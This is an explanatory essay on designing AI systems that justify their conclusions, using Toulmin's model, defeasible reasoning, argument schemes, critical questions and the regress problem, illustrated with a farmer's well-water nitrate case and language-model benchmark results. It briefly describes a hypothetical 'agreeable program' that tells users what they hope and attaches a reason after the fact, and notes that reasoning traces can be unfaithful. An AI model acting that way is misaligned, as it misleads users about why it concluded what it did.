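# Designing AI systems that produce structured justifications for their conclusions

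## What a justification is, and what it means for an AI system to give its own

A justification consists of the reasons that make a conclusion worth accepting. People ask for one when they have to act on a conclusion they did not reach themselves, such as a doctor's diagnosis. A structured justification sets out the reasons as separate, linked parts, so that a reader can question one premise or step without accepting or rejecting the whole. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply many such conclusions and readily give reasons for them. Those reasons may be poor, and even good ones may have nothing to do with how the system reached its conclusion.

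The subject draws on two older fields. Epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, covers what makes a belief reasonable. Argumentation theory is the study of how people support and attack claims. *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (van Eemeren et al., 2014) describes two decades of growing exchange between argumentation theory and computer science.

Suppose a farmer asks an AI system whether the water in the farm's well is within the US limit for nitrate, which is 10 milligrams per litre (mg/L), measured as nitrogen. The system answers that it is, and gives a laboratory report of 6 mg/L as its reason. The farmer objects that they remember the sample being taken before a flood. The system replies that, according to the laboratory's log, the sample was taken after the flood.

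### Justification and explanation

Someone who asks why the system concluded that the well is within the limit may want support for the conclusion, or may want to know what produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) separates the reasons people appeal to when they justify an action or attitude from those they appeal to when they explain it. A later entry, *Reasons for Action* (2016), gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still be as good a reason for the tax, but it would not explain why she introduced it.

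The same distinction applies to conclusions. An explanation, as used here, is an account of what caused a system to give its output. Even a complete and accurate explanation may not give anyone a reason to accept that output. A justification offers such a reason, and it can be sound without describing anything that happened inside the system.

Suppose three programs all conclude that the well's nitrate level is within the limit. The comparing program checks the figure in the laboratory report against the limit of 10 and gives that comparison as its reason. This reason both justifies the conclusion and explains how the program reached it. The agreeable program has the same report, but it gives whatever answer the user seems to hope for and then copies the figure into its reply as a reason. The figure justifies the conclusion but doesn't explain why the program reached it. The tasting program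 has no report. It relies on the farmer's remark that the water tastes fine, and says so. That explanation is true, but it doesn't justify the conclusion, because nitrate has no taste.

### Having good reasons and relying on them

Epistemologists describe the difference between the comparing program and the agreeable one with the terms propositional and doxastic justification. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, trace the distinction to Roderick Firth in 1978. A person has propositional justification for a claim when they have sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not they do. Someone who knows that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, has justification to believe that Simon is probably home even if the thought never occurs to them. Doxastic justification belongs to an actual belief. It is usually defined as requiring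 sufficient reasons, the belief itself, and an appropriate connection between them, which most epistemologists call the basing relation.

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* uses two jurors to show the difference between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons. Miss Knowit and Miss Not have heard the same strong evidence that Mr. Mansour is guilty, and both believe that he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Miss Not's belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but she does not know that he is guilty because she does not base her belief on those reasons.

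Turri goes on to argue that relying on good reasons is still not enough. Mr. Ponens and Mr. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. Both infer from these premises alone that the Spurs will win. But Lacy uses a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises, so his belief is unjustified even though his premises and conclusion are faultless. This is a problem for anyone designing a system that has to justify itself, because a reader who sees only true premises and a correct conclusion can't tell whether the step between them was good. The reader also has to be able to inspect the rule behind that step.

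Philosophers disagree about what it is for a belief to be based on a reason. On causal accounts, the reason must cause or sustain the belief. The standard problem is that a belief can be caused in the wrong way. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repeats Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who sees Sylvia, drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief but is no evidence for it. A similar problem can arise with machines. A laboratory report might sway a program through its letterhead rather than the figure it contains. Deleting the whole report would then change the answer and wrongly suggest that the figure had mattered. Changing only the figure would be a better test.

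On doxastic accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the believer takes that reason to be a good one. The case usually offered against a purely causal view is Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer, who believes that his client is innocent because of a card reading. He later finds a complicated argument and recognises that it establishes his client's innocence, but only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer held that the lawyer now knows his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because the belief still depends entirely on the cards. The dispute matters for an AI system that reaches an answer one way and then finds a sound argument for it. On Lehrer's view, that argument can become the system's reason for the answer, but on Goldman's it does not, however good the argument is.

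*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists two further accounts. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. On the other, a belief rests on the reasons the believer would give in its defence if asked. A program that generates text can meet this last standard much too easily, and the agreeable program would meet it. The causal and dispositional accounts are more useful to an engineer because each suggests an experiment in which the engineer alters or withdraws the reason and sees what happens to the conclusion.

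### Language models and their reasoning traces

Most systems that now give reasons in ordinary language contain a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes an answer one piece at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps before the answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace.

The trace and the reasons in the final answer are different texts, and neither is a direct record of the computation. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) therefore evaluates them separately, as the reasoning before a verdict and the justification after it. The full trace was not always available. GPT-5.4 returned its trace encrypted, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries, which can misrepresent the original reasoning. Even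 a full trace may not be faithful, meaning it may not match what determined the output.

Doxastic justification requires a belief, so it may not apply to language models at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions the argument that models have beliefs because they know things. A model can correctly name the capital of France, but people also learn facts from a dictionary, and it seems doubtful that the dictionary knows them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests how models' confidence and answers change with different kinds of evidence. The models were confident and accurate when given true and relevant evidence, but responded inconsistently when given conflicting evidence. This suggests a partial and unreliable link between evidence and conclusion. Designers don't need to settle whether a system has beliefs to ask whether its conclusion depends on the reason it gives in the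 way that reason would warrant.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) compared how often a language model's actions worked with how often its stated hypotheses were right. In one task, the model chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, to make the resulting program run faster. Its choices helped 72% of the time, but its hypothesis about the effect matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one run, the model proposed to speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which are failed attempts to find data in fast memory. The program got faster, by about 1.3% at best, but the cache-miss rate hardly changed.

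In the other task, the model tuned the training of a neural network and could see direct measures of how training was going. 90% of its hypotheses matched the measurements, but only 60% of its actions helped. It once correctly diagnosed an unstable training run, but the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17 after the remedy it chose.

Chacón Sartori concludes that the models lack a proper basing relation between explanation and action. The compiler result somewhat supports that reading, since a model that makes a good choice but wrongly explains its effect is at best lucky. The tuning result supports it less, because an action can rest on a correct explanation and still fail, as when a doctor prescribes a drug based on a correct diagnosis and the drug doesn't work. Neither task directly tested whether the model would have acted differently had it held a different hypothesis. The two tasks do establish,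 for their two domains, that an orderly account from a model is weak evidence that the account is correct or that the action will work.

### From a fluent paragraph to separate parts

A language model asked about the well might write, "Nitrate is a complex issue, but testing clearly shows that your water is well within the recommended range, so there is no cause for concern." The sentence is fluent and may be true, but it omits which test was done, when it was done, the nitrate level measured and the recommended limit. It also omits what would make the conclusion wrong, so a farmer who remembers the flood has no specific premise to challenge.

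*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses the term "premature closure" for one habit in such writing, which is to present a question as resolved before the argument supports that. Usually a marker of certainty such as "it is clear that" appears where a step in the argument should be.

What the paragraph should contain depends on what arguments are for. On a rhetorical theory, an argument succeeds once the audience believes the conclusion, so the paragraph might do very well. Lumer (2026), in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, defends the rival view that arguments should lead people to justified belief. On this view, a good argument works as a kind of checklist, with reasons that list everything the reader has to check to establish that the conclusion is true or acceptable. Lumer adds that keeping a record of the main steps lets people review a conclusion later if something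 incompatible with it turns up, which is the farmer's situation after the flood.

The best-known list of the parts of a justification comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument*, first published in 1958. Toulmin complained that logicians since Aristotle had sorted arguments only into premises and conclusions. Lawyers make many more distinctions, so he took the law court as his model. When someone makes a claim, a challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?" The answer is data. The challenger may accept the data and still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts would not help, because the same question would arise about them. The answer has to be a warrant, a general rule that licenses the step from the data to the claim. In Toulmin's example, the datum that Harry was born in Bermuda supports the claim that he is a British subject, and the warrant is that a man born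 in Bermuda will be a British subject.

Hitchcock and Verheij (2006) describe the rest of the model in *Introduction*. Backing supports the warrant if the challenger doubts the warrant itself, and might be a statute in one field and statistics in another. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim. A rebuttal states when the warrant would not apply. The invented well case breaks down as follows.

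| Part | What it does | In the well case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | The well is within the nitrate limit of 10 mg/L |
| Data | Supply the facts that support the claim | The laboratory report gives 6 mg/L |
| Warrant | Licenses the step from data to claim | One may take a laboratory's reading of a well sample as the level in the well |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | The laboratory has measured samples of known strength accurately |
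| Qualifier | Marks the strength of the claim | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Names circumstances that set the warrant aside | Unless something, such as a flood, has changed the water since sampling |

The farmer's objection now has a place: it asserts that the rebuttal condition holds. The system's reply denies it.

The labels are hard to apply in practice. Toulmin conceded that the same sentence can state a fact on one occasion and justify an inference on another. Hitchcock and Verheij report that students have great difficulty telling data from warrants, and that scholars still disagree about whether a warrant is a general rule or just the particular conditional "if these data, then this claim". A program that assigns the labels will have the same difficulty. The model is still used, however. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the commitments of AI agents, takes its list of parts from Toulmin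 and its questions from a catalogue of common argument patterns.

### Reasoning that new information can overturn

The word "presumably" marks a conclusion that new information could overturn, which ordinary deductive logic does not allow. If Edith is going to Vienna or Rome, and she is not going to Rome, then she is going to Vienna, and no further premise can invalidate the inference. Most everyday reasoning lacks this security. Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, gives the example of Peter, a professor of economics who says that lower taxes raise productivity. It is sensible to believe him because experts are usually right in their own field. But if we then learn that Peter has political ambitions, and that people with such ambitions are often unreliable about taxes, it becomes sensible to withdraw the conclusion, although it was reasonable to draw it before.

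A step of this kind is defeasible, meaning it supports its conclusion for now but further information can overturn it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the term in 1948, according to *Defeasible Reasoning* by the epistemologist John Pollock. In court, for example, a claimant can prove every fact that a claim normally requires and still lose because some further circumstance makes the case an exception. Computer scientists independently found the same phenomenon while trying to program common sense, and called it non-monotonic reasoning. Van Eemeren and colleagues treat a 1987 paper by Pollock as the turning point, because in it he pointed out that the two fields were studying the same thing.

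The well argument contains both sorts of step. No one can dispute that 6 is less than 10. The step from the figure in the report to the level in the well is defeasible, and this is the step the farmer objects to.

Pollock also saw that defeasible reasons can fail in two ways. In *Justification and Defeat* he defines a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. A second laboratory's reading of 14 mg/L would rebut the claim about the well. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. In Pollock's standard example, the fact that an object looks red is normally a reason to think it is red, but not for someone who knows that red lights are shining on it. The lights are not evidence that the object is some other colour, because red things look red under red light too.

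The farmer's objection is an undercutting one. The farmer accepts that the laboratory measured 6 mg/L. The flood is no reason to think the level is now above 10, because floodwater might have carried nitrate in or diluted what was there. If the objection stands and there is no other evidence, the right conclusion is that nobody knows whether the well is within the limit. A system that registered only that the user disagrees might switch to saying that the water is over the limit, which is also unsupported. After a rebutting attack, by contrast, there are two conflicting readings to weigh.

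Prakken adds undermining, an attack on a premise. If the report turned out to describe a neighbour's well, the argument would lose its premise that this well's reading is 6 mg/L. The system's reply to the farmer is also an undermining attack, on the objection's premise that the sample dates from before the flood. If the reply succeeds, the objection fails and the original argument stands again.

Toulmin used "rebuttal" for a circumstance that sets the warrant aside, which is closer to what Pollock calls undercutting than to what he calls rebutting. From here on, "rebutting" has Pollock's meaning.

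### What self-justification requires

Self-justification means that a system gives the reasons for its own conclusion and defends them when questioned. Filling in the parts of Toulmin's model is a start, but the system also needs to recognise what kind of reason it is using, because a laboratory report and a farmer's memory can be wrong in different ways and call for different questions. There must also be limits on what it may offer as a reason. Otherwise it could support the claim about the well with its own confidence in that claim, or answer every doubt about the log with another document that raises the same doubt.

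The reasons need to be in a form that a program can compute with, so that it can work out whether the claim still stands when the farmer brings up the flood, and again when the system produces the log. They also need a link to the system's own reasoning. If the figure in the report were 14 instead of 6, the answer should change, but the agreeable program would give the same answer.

The last element is a test that someone other than the system can apply. The farmer might ask whether the log records the sampling date or the date the sample reached the laboratory. A sample taken before the flood could easily have arrived after it, so a system with a real justification should either have the sampling date or withdraw its reply.

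## Argument schemes and critical questions

An argument that only links a premise to a conclusion ("the report gives 6 mg/L, so the well is within the limit") doesn't help anyone find the questions that would expose a mistake. For example, the laboratory that tested the well might have used a badly calibrated instrument, or the farmer might have mixed up two visits by the person who took the samples.

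An argument scheme is a common pattern of defeasible reasoning, with named premises, a conclusion, and a set of critical questions that each identify one way such an argument can fail. The standard catalogue is *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, counts 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes in it. For example, a farmer who argues that the water must be safe because all the neighbours think so is making an argument from popular opinion. The critical questions for that scheme in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), which describes a program for writing such questions, include whether most people really hold the opinion and whether they have reliable evidence for it.

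*A functional perspective on argumentation schemes* analyzes a simple scheme, the argument from position to know. In its example, Ms. Peters would know if Mr. Jones had been at a party, and she says that he was, so presumably he was. The two premises need different support, such as proof that she was at the party for the first and a recording of her statement for the second. Speakers usually leave two further premises unspoken: the rule that leads from the spoken premises to the conclusion, and the assumption that circumstances are normal for applying it. Once both are explicit, a critic can reject the rule altogether, or accept it in general and argue that this case is an exception.

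The farmer who brings up the flood is arguing for an exception, but a program that stores only "report supports claim" cannot record the argument as one.

### The argument from expert opinion

Walton, Reed and Macagno's scheme for relying on an expert has two premises and a conclusion:

- Major premise: source E is an expert in subject S, which contains proposition A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
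- Conclusion: A is true.

In the well case, E is the laboratory, S is water testing and A is the proposition that the well water contains 6 mg/L of nitrate. The table gives the six critical questions, a version of each for the laboratory, and the part of the argument that an unfavourable answer would attack.

| Critical question | For the laboratory | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | Does it measure nitrate accurately? | The step (undercutting) |
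| Field: is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Does it test water, or only soil? | The major premise (undermining) |
| Opinion: what did E assert that implies A? | What exactly does the report state? | The minor premise (undermining) |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | Does it have a stake in a low reading? | The step (undercutting) |
| Consistency: does A fit with what other experts assert? | Has another laboratory found a different level? | The conclusion (rebutting) |
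| Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the assertion? | Did it measure this sample, or copy last year's figure? | The step (undercutting) |

The third column is partly a matter of judgement. A laboratory with a bad enough record might not count as an expert, and then the expertise question attacks the major premise. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes a similar classification by Verheij, which has a separate group for conditions on the proper use of a scheme. The backup evidence question might belong in that group.

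The opinion question uncovers the problem even though none of the six questions mentions a flood, because the laboratory asserted only that a particular bottle of water contained 6 mg/L. To get from the bottle to the well as it is today, the system needs a second argument with its own questions, such as whether the water came from this well and whether anything has changed since. If the system had defined A as the level in the sample, it could have answered all six questions perfectly without considering the farmer's objection. The way a system divides its argument into steps therefore affects which doubts its questions can raise.

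### Who has to answer

Suppose the farmer asks whether the laboratory is biased but gives no reason for suspecting it. Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of how the question affects the argument. Under the shifting burden theory, the question alone defeats the argument until the arguer answers it. Under the backup evidence theory, the question has no effect until the questioner offers some evidence of bias. Neither works well as a rule for every question. The first would let anyone defeat a sound argument just by asking the critical questions on the list, and the second would let a system refuse to tell the farmer whether the laboratory had measured anything until the farmer offered evidence that it hadn't.

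Their own model, Carneades, treats critical questions as additional premises and has a different rule for each kind of premise. The arguer must support an ordinary premise from the outset. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the arguer must defend it. An exception counts against the argument only when the questioner has shown that it applies. (Many other systems turn each critical question into an attacking argument, according to *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), which gives a medical scheme for proposing a treatment as its example.)

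Gordon and colleagues use Dutch civil law to show why ordinary premises need their own rule. A claimant argues that a contract exists because they made an offer and the defendant accepted it. This argument is not enough without evidence of the offer and the acceptance, even if the defendant never replies. Once the claimant produces witnesses, the court must accept the facts if the defendant still doesn't dispute them.

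For the well, a designer might treat the laboratory's report of 6 mg/L as an ordinary premise, so the system has to produce the report before anyone asks. The laboratory's competence could be an assumption, which the system needn't mention unless the farmer raises it. The system would then have to point to an accreditation or a record of accurate tests. Bias and conflicting results make more sense as exceptions, since otherwise the system would have to prove that no laboratory anywhere disagrees. The flood is an exception too, and the farmer's memory of the sampling date is evidence for it. The designer also has to decide whether a memory is enough evidence, which Carneades handles with adjustable standards of proof.

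These allocations can vary. Gordon and colleagues note that civil procedure may place the burden on whichever party has better access to the evidence. An AI system that can search public water records has better access than the farmer, so there is good reason to make the system look for conflicting tests itself.

A system needs a rule like this to determine when it has answered enough questions. Under Carneades, it can stop when its ordinary premises have support, it has defended every assumption that the user questioned, and nobody has established an exception. Without a rule, it might stop whenever the user gives up, or keep answering idle questions indefinitely. *TRACE* includes a simpler measure, the number of critical questions answered divided by the number that apply. This helps to spot neglected questions, but it can't replace a stopping rule, because a system could answer five out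 of six questions and leave out the one that would have defeated its argument.

Even a full set of answers supports a conclusion only provisionally. Walton, Reed and Macagno themselves wondered whether someone who has heard answers to all six questions must then accept the expert's opinion. Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, ask what happens if there is a relevant seventh question. *A functional perspective on argumentation schemes* holds that no list of abnormal circumstances can be complete, even in principle, so there may always be another relevant question.

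### Whether a common pattern is a good one

Walton collected his schemes from the arguments people actually make. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) raised the early objection that people's use of a pattern of argument does not show that its conclusions are warranted. For example, many people judge whether water is safe by its taste, which is unreliable.

In a much fuller critique, Lumer holds that a good argument guarantees that its conclusion is acceptable, meaning true, close to the truth or probably true. Its premises must be true and must support the conclusion by deduction, induction or probability. Most of Walton's schemes omit a premise needed to link the others to the conclusion. For example, the farmer can infer little about the water from an expert laboratory's report of 6 mg/L unless expert laboratories are usually right, and the scheme neither includes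 that premise nor indicates how often they are right. Critical questions can expose the gap, but the argument's success then depends on an opponent's moves. Lumer concludes that the schemes are not an effective way to reach justified beliefs and that Walton has not really justified the schemes themselves. He would instead start from epistemological principles and design schemes to fit them.

Walton defended his schemes on practical grounds, as a means of acquiring knowledge. This defense has considerable merit. The farmer has to decide what to drink today and may have no figure for how often laboratories are right, so a provisional conclusion with known weak points is more useful to them than no conclusion. The critical questions also don't require an opponent, since, as Lumer himself allows, the author or a reader of an argument can use them too. But none of this establishes how much confidence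 a given scheme deserves.

Hahn and Hornikx try to supply that measure while keeping the schemes. They combine them with Bayesian probability, in which probabilities represent degrees of belief and Bayes' theorem determines how far evidence should change them. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the theorem can take this form:

P(h | e) / P(not h | e) = (P(e | h) / P(e | not h)) × (P(h) / P(not h))

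The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the evidence, and the last ratio is the odds before the evidence. The ratio in between, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In Hahn and Hornikx's example, large numbers of people with digital cameras are evidence that London is a tourist destination, because there would be fewer if it were not. Cars with four wheels would be there either way, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they are not evidence for the hypothesis.

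Invented figures show how this applies to the well. Before seeing the report, the farmer thinks the well is equally likely to be within the limit or over it. A report of a level below the limit has a probability of 0.95 if the well is within the limit and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 19, and the farmer should now be 95% confident that the well is within the limit. If a flood has since changed the water so much that the old sample carries no information about it, the ratio falls to 1 and the farmer's confidence returns to 50%, as it should when an argument is undercut. If there is no flood but a second, equally accurate laboratory independently reports a level over the limit, its ratio of 1 to 19 cancels the first, and the farmer's confidence is again 50%.

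The probability is the same in both cases, but the farmer should respond differently. Retesting the original bottle might settle the disagreement between the laboratories, but it wouldn't address the flood. A system that reported only the 50% would leave out this difference, so the labelled parts of the argument are still useful alongside the probabilities.

The Bayesian reading explains why arguments of the same form can differ in strength. "Ghosts exist, because no one has proved that they don't" is a bad argument. "This drug is safe, because clinical trials found no side effects" has the same form but is often a good argument, since trials would probably have revealed any side effects. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) puts a reconstructed set of Walton's critical questions about expert opinion into a Bayesian network, a diagram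 of variables linked by conditional probabilities.

The three views would lead to different designs. A designer who follows Walton would give the system a library of schemes, have it name the one it is using, and let users ask the critical questions. One who follows Lumer would have the system state and support the missing premise, here that laboratories of this kind are usually right, before it presents the conclusion. One who follows Hahn and Hornikx would keep the scheme as a guide to what matters and add estimates of how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. Those estimates are realistic for a laboratory that has measured many samples of known strength. They would be little better than guesses for one farmer's memory of one afternoon, although Hahn and Hornikx point out that people may find ratios easier to judge than absolute probabilities. It seems sensible to use schemes to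 find the questions, and to require an explicit premise, with figures where they exist, to judge whether an answer is good enough.

### How well language models recognise schemes

All these designs require the system to identify each argument's scheme. If it mistakes the laboratory report for an argument from example, it will ask whether the example is typical instead of whether the laboratory is reliable. Early results were poor. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) reports that BERT, an older language model, chose the correct category out of seven only 27.5% of the time.

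Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, asked seven newer models to assign each of 686 arguments from the debating website Kialo to one of seven schemes. They compared the models' choices with human labels and scored them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives every scheme equal weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring 0.65 when its prompt included two examples of each scheme and short descriptions written by ChatGPT. Without the examples and descriptions, it scored 0.56, and adding an instruction to think step by step lowered that to 0.50. ERNIE, another model of BERT's generation, had already reached 0.63 on the same data.

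The models did far better on arguments written by other models than on those written by people. On four schemes found in both collections, the best score was 0.72 for the human arguments and a perfect 1.00 for the generated ones. The reason is clear from the examples. A generated argument from expert opinion begins by saying that Dr. Nora Volkow is an expert in neuroscience and drug abuse research, which almost names the scheme. A human-written one reads, "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO." Expert opinion was the second most often misclassified scheme in the human collection, after cause to effect, and models tended to mistake it for an argument from example or from consequences.

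This is more encouraging for self-justification than the score of 0.65 suggests, because a system that writes its own argument can set out the premises in the tidy form that models recognise. It still has to understand the farmer's objections, which will look more like the Kialo arguments. A perfect score on tidy text also doesn't show that a system would choose the scheme that fits its own reasons, since a classifier would correctly label an argument from expert opinion even if the system had only guessed.

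*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, testing eleven models on 46 tasks from 33 datasets. It groups scheme classification with four other tasks, which involve detecting fallacies and personal attacks and identifying the warrant that connects a reason to a claim. GPT-4.1 had the highest average F1 for this group, 0.560 with a few examples in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning again lowered scores, to 0.465 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.526 to 0.396 for Llama 3.3, the best of the openly available models on these tasks. Ajjour and colleagues attribute many of the errors to emotional language and to models not following instructions, and one model, Qwen3-32b, often failed to finish its reasoning. So part of the drop comes from how the models handled the prompt rather than from what they understood about arguments. Neither study included the much stronger models released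 since.

### How well they write critical questions

An argument scheme supplies only template questions, such as "Is E reliable?", which a system must adapt to the case, for example by asking about a particular laboratory and sample. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) tests this skill using 220 passages of real debate, on subjects from US politics to airline policy. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled nearly 5,000 questions about the passages as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A useful question has an answer that could challenge an argument in the text. Eleven models each wrote three questions per passage for 34 of the passages, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an average of 56.65 out of 100. Many of its questions were variants of "What evidence supports the claim that...?"

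The results for judging questions were worse. Calvo Figueras and Agerri measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.54. A model that matched new questions to ones people had already labelled reached 0.57. When models decided for themselves whether a question was useful, none exceeded 0.1, even with detailed guidelines.

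In the same year, thirteen teams competed on these 34 passages (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). The team from ELLIS Alicante won with a score of 67.6, against 52.9 for the better of two simple baselines. With three questions per passage, the winner produced 69 useful questions out of 102, and the baseline produced 54. The runner-up produced 64 useful questions, so the order at the top could easily have been different on another set of passages.

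The winning system used GPT-4o to write eight candidate questions, half of them tied to argument schemes, and then to pick three. Every team that added a step for selecting or ranking questions reported an improvement, so models' judgement of questions evidently has some value, despite the kappa figures. Three of the top four teams used schemes. Two other teams tried schemes but dropped them because the gains were too small, and one of these found that they made its questions rigid and formulaic. Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that schemes make questions more useful but less varied, which would explain why using them for only half the candidates worked well.

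Some of the failures would be serious in a real exchange. In one passage, Hillary Clinton says she opposed a trade agreement once she had seen its terms but doesn't name it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. In another, a debate moderator accuses Donald Trump of having lied for years. Many systems sided with the moderator and produced questions for Trump instead of questioning the accusation. A system meant to challenge its own argument could make the same mistake and produce questions that only prompt it to repeat its case.

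These tests all concern other people's arguments. *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) was an earlier attempt to apply the questions to a model's own reasoning. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe it as a prompting method that adds Toulmin's model and critical questions to step-by-step reasoning, with the aim of improving logic and mathematics. Self-questioning is easier in mathematics, because a model that doubts a step can often work it out again. It is harder in the well example, because a model can't find out whether the laboratory is reliable by thinking for longer. If it answers "yes" with no record to point to, the farmer has no more reason to trust the report than before. Henselmans and colleagues have someone else ask the questions and score the answers.

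## Circularity, regress and other limits on what can count as a reason

Every answer to a critical question is a new claim, which the farmer can question in turn. The system holds that the sample was taken after the flood because the laboratory's log gives a later date. If the farmer asks why the log should be trusted, the system can answer that the person who took the sample filled it in at the well, but the farmer can then ask how the system knows that. If the farmer keeps asking, the system can stop at a claim for which it gives no further reason, return to a claim it has already used, or keep producing new reasons without end. None of these options looks satisfactory, because stopping seems arbitrary, returning to an earlier claim assumes what it is supposed to prove, and an endless chain never reaches a claim that could support the rest.

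Peter Klein, in *Infinitism*, finds the regress problem in Aristotle and in the Pyrrhonian sceptics, ancient philosophers who concluded that people should suspend judgement. Aikin (2008), in *Three Objections to the Epistemic Theory of Argument Rebutted*, states it as three plausible principles that can't all be true: a justified belief needs a further reason, that reason must itself be justified, and no infinite chain of reasons justifies anything. Each standard answer rejects one of them. Aikin adds that each answer also works as practical advice to someone making an argument. The answers can therefore guide a designer deciding what a system does at a leaf premise, a premise for which the justification gives no further reason.

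### What to do at a leaf premise

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from further reasons. Aikin's examples include "I have a headache" and "2 + 2 = 4". A designer who applied this view would list the kinds of claim that may serve as leaves, such as arithmetic, instrument readings and the wording of a document that the user can open. The system would keep supplying reasons until every branch ended in one of these. "The log gives this date" could be a leaf, but "The sample dates from after the flood" would need further support because it depends on what the log's date means.

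Klein objects that someone can always ask why a chain of reasons may stop at beliefs of the favoured kind. If such beliefs are likely to be true, that is a further reason and the chain has continued; otherwise, stopping there is arbitrary. He imagines a "Wednesday foundationalist", who thinks that any belief formed on a Wednesday needs no further support. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, answers a similar demand, that an experience can't justify a belief until the believer has also justified trusting such experiences. By the same reasoning, this enlarged condition should need its own justification, and so on forever. At some point it has to be enough that a condition holds, and Alston asks why that shouldn't be true of the first condition.

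The system needn't justify using instruments in every conversation, but whoever maintains the list of permitted leaves should have evidence that each kind is usually accurate.

Coherentists deny that support has to run in a line. In the more common version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* calls holistic coherentism, a belief is justified by belonging to a set of beliefs that support one another. A coherentist system would compare the date in the log with the courier's receipt, the laboratory's invoice and the weather service's record of the flood. This is good practice, but agreement among records is evidence only to the extent that they had a chance to conflict. It means little if one author wrote them all to agree, and a language model can easily produce a receipt, an invoice and a log that fit together perfectly.

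Klein's own answer, infinitism, accepts the endless chain. It rests on what *Finite Reasons Without Foundations* (2014) calls his principles of avoiding circularity and avoiding arbitrariness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, the first means that no reason for a claim may be the claim itself or a conjunction that contains it, and the second means that no reason is sufficiently justified without a further reason. Klein doesn't require anyone to recite infinitely many reasons, only "enough" of them, and how many that is depends partly on the context. Every chain anyone gives ends, but its last reason stays open to challenge. An infinitist system would therefore mark each leaf as provisional. If the farmer raised a legitimate doubt about one, the system would have to find a further reason or lower its confidence in everything that rests on that leaf.

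The usual objection to infinitism is that if each reason gets its support only from the next, no reason has any support to pass on. Klein replies that giving a reason creates a new kind of support, which the reason itself may not yet have. He accepts that even an unsupported reason gives a belief some support this way, but denies that the result is knowledge. This is hard to accept for an AI system, which could then improve the standing of any claim by making up a reason for it. Fumerton, in a chapter also titled *Infinitism*, argues that Klein may have explained when a belief is defensible, but not when it is justified. That seems right, and it also shows why infinitism is useful here. A system that must answer questions needs to be able to defend its claims, even though a successful defence doesn't guarantee that they are justified.

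The three answers are largely compatible as instructions to a machine, since a system can stop at a recorded measurement, compare it with other records, and reopen the matter when someone challenges it. They conflict when the farmer challenges a leaf and the system finds nothing more to offer. A foundationalist system could keep the claim if the leaf is of a permitted kind, whereas an infinitist one would have to weaken it. *Finite Reasons Without Foundations* proposes a middle course in which what counts as a reason depends on context and a finite chain can satisfy both of Klein's principles. For the well, the context includes the farmer's memory that the sampling happened before the flood. This memory gives the system good reason to check whether the log is right, though idle curiosity might not.

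### When a source vouches for itself

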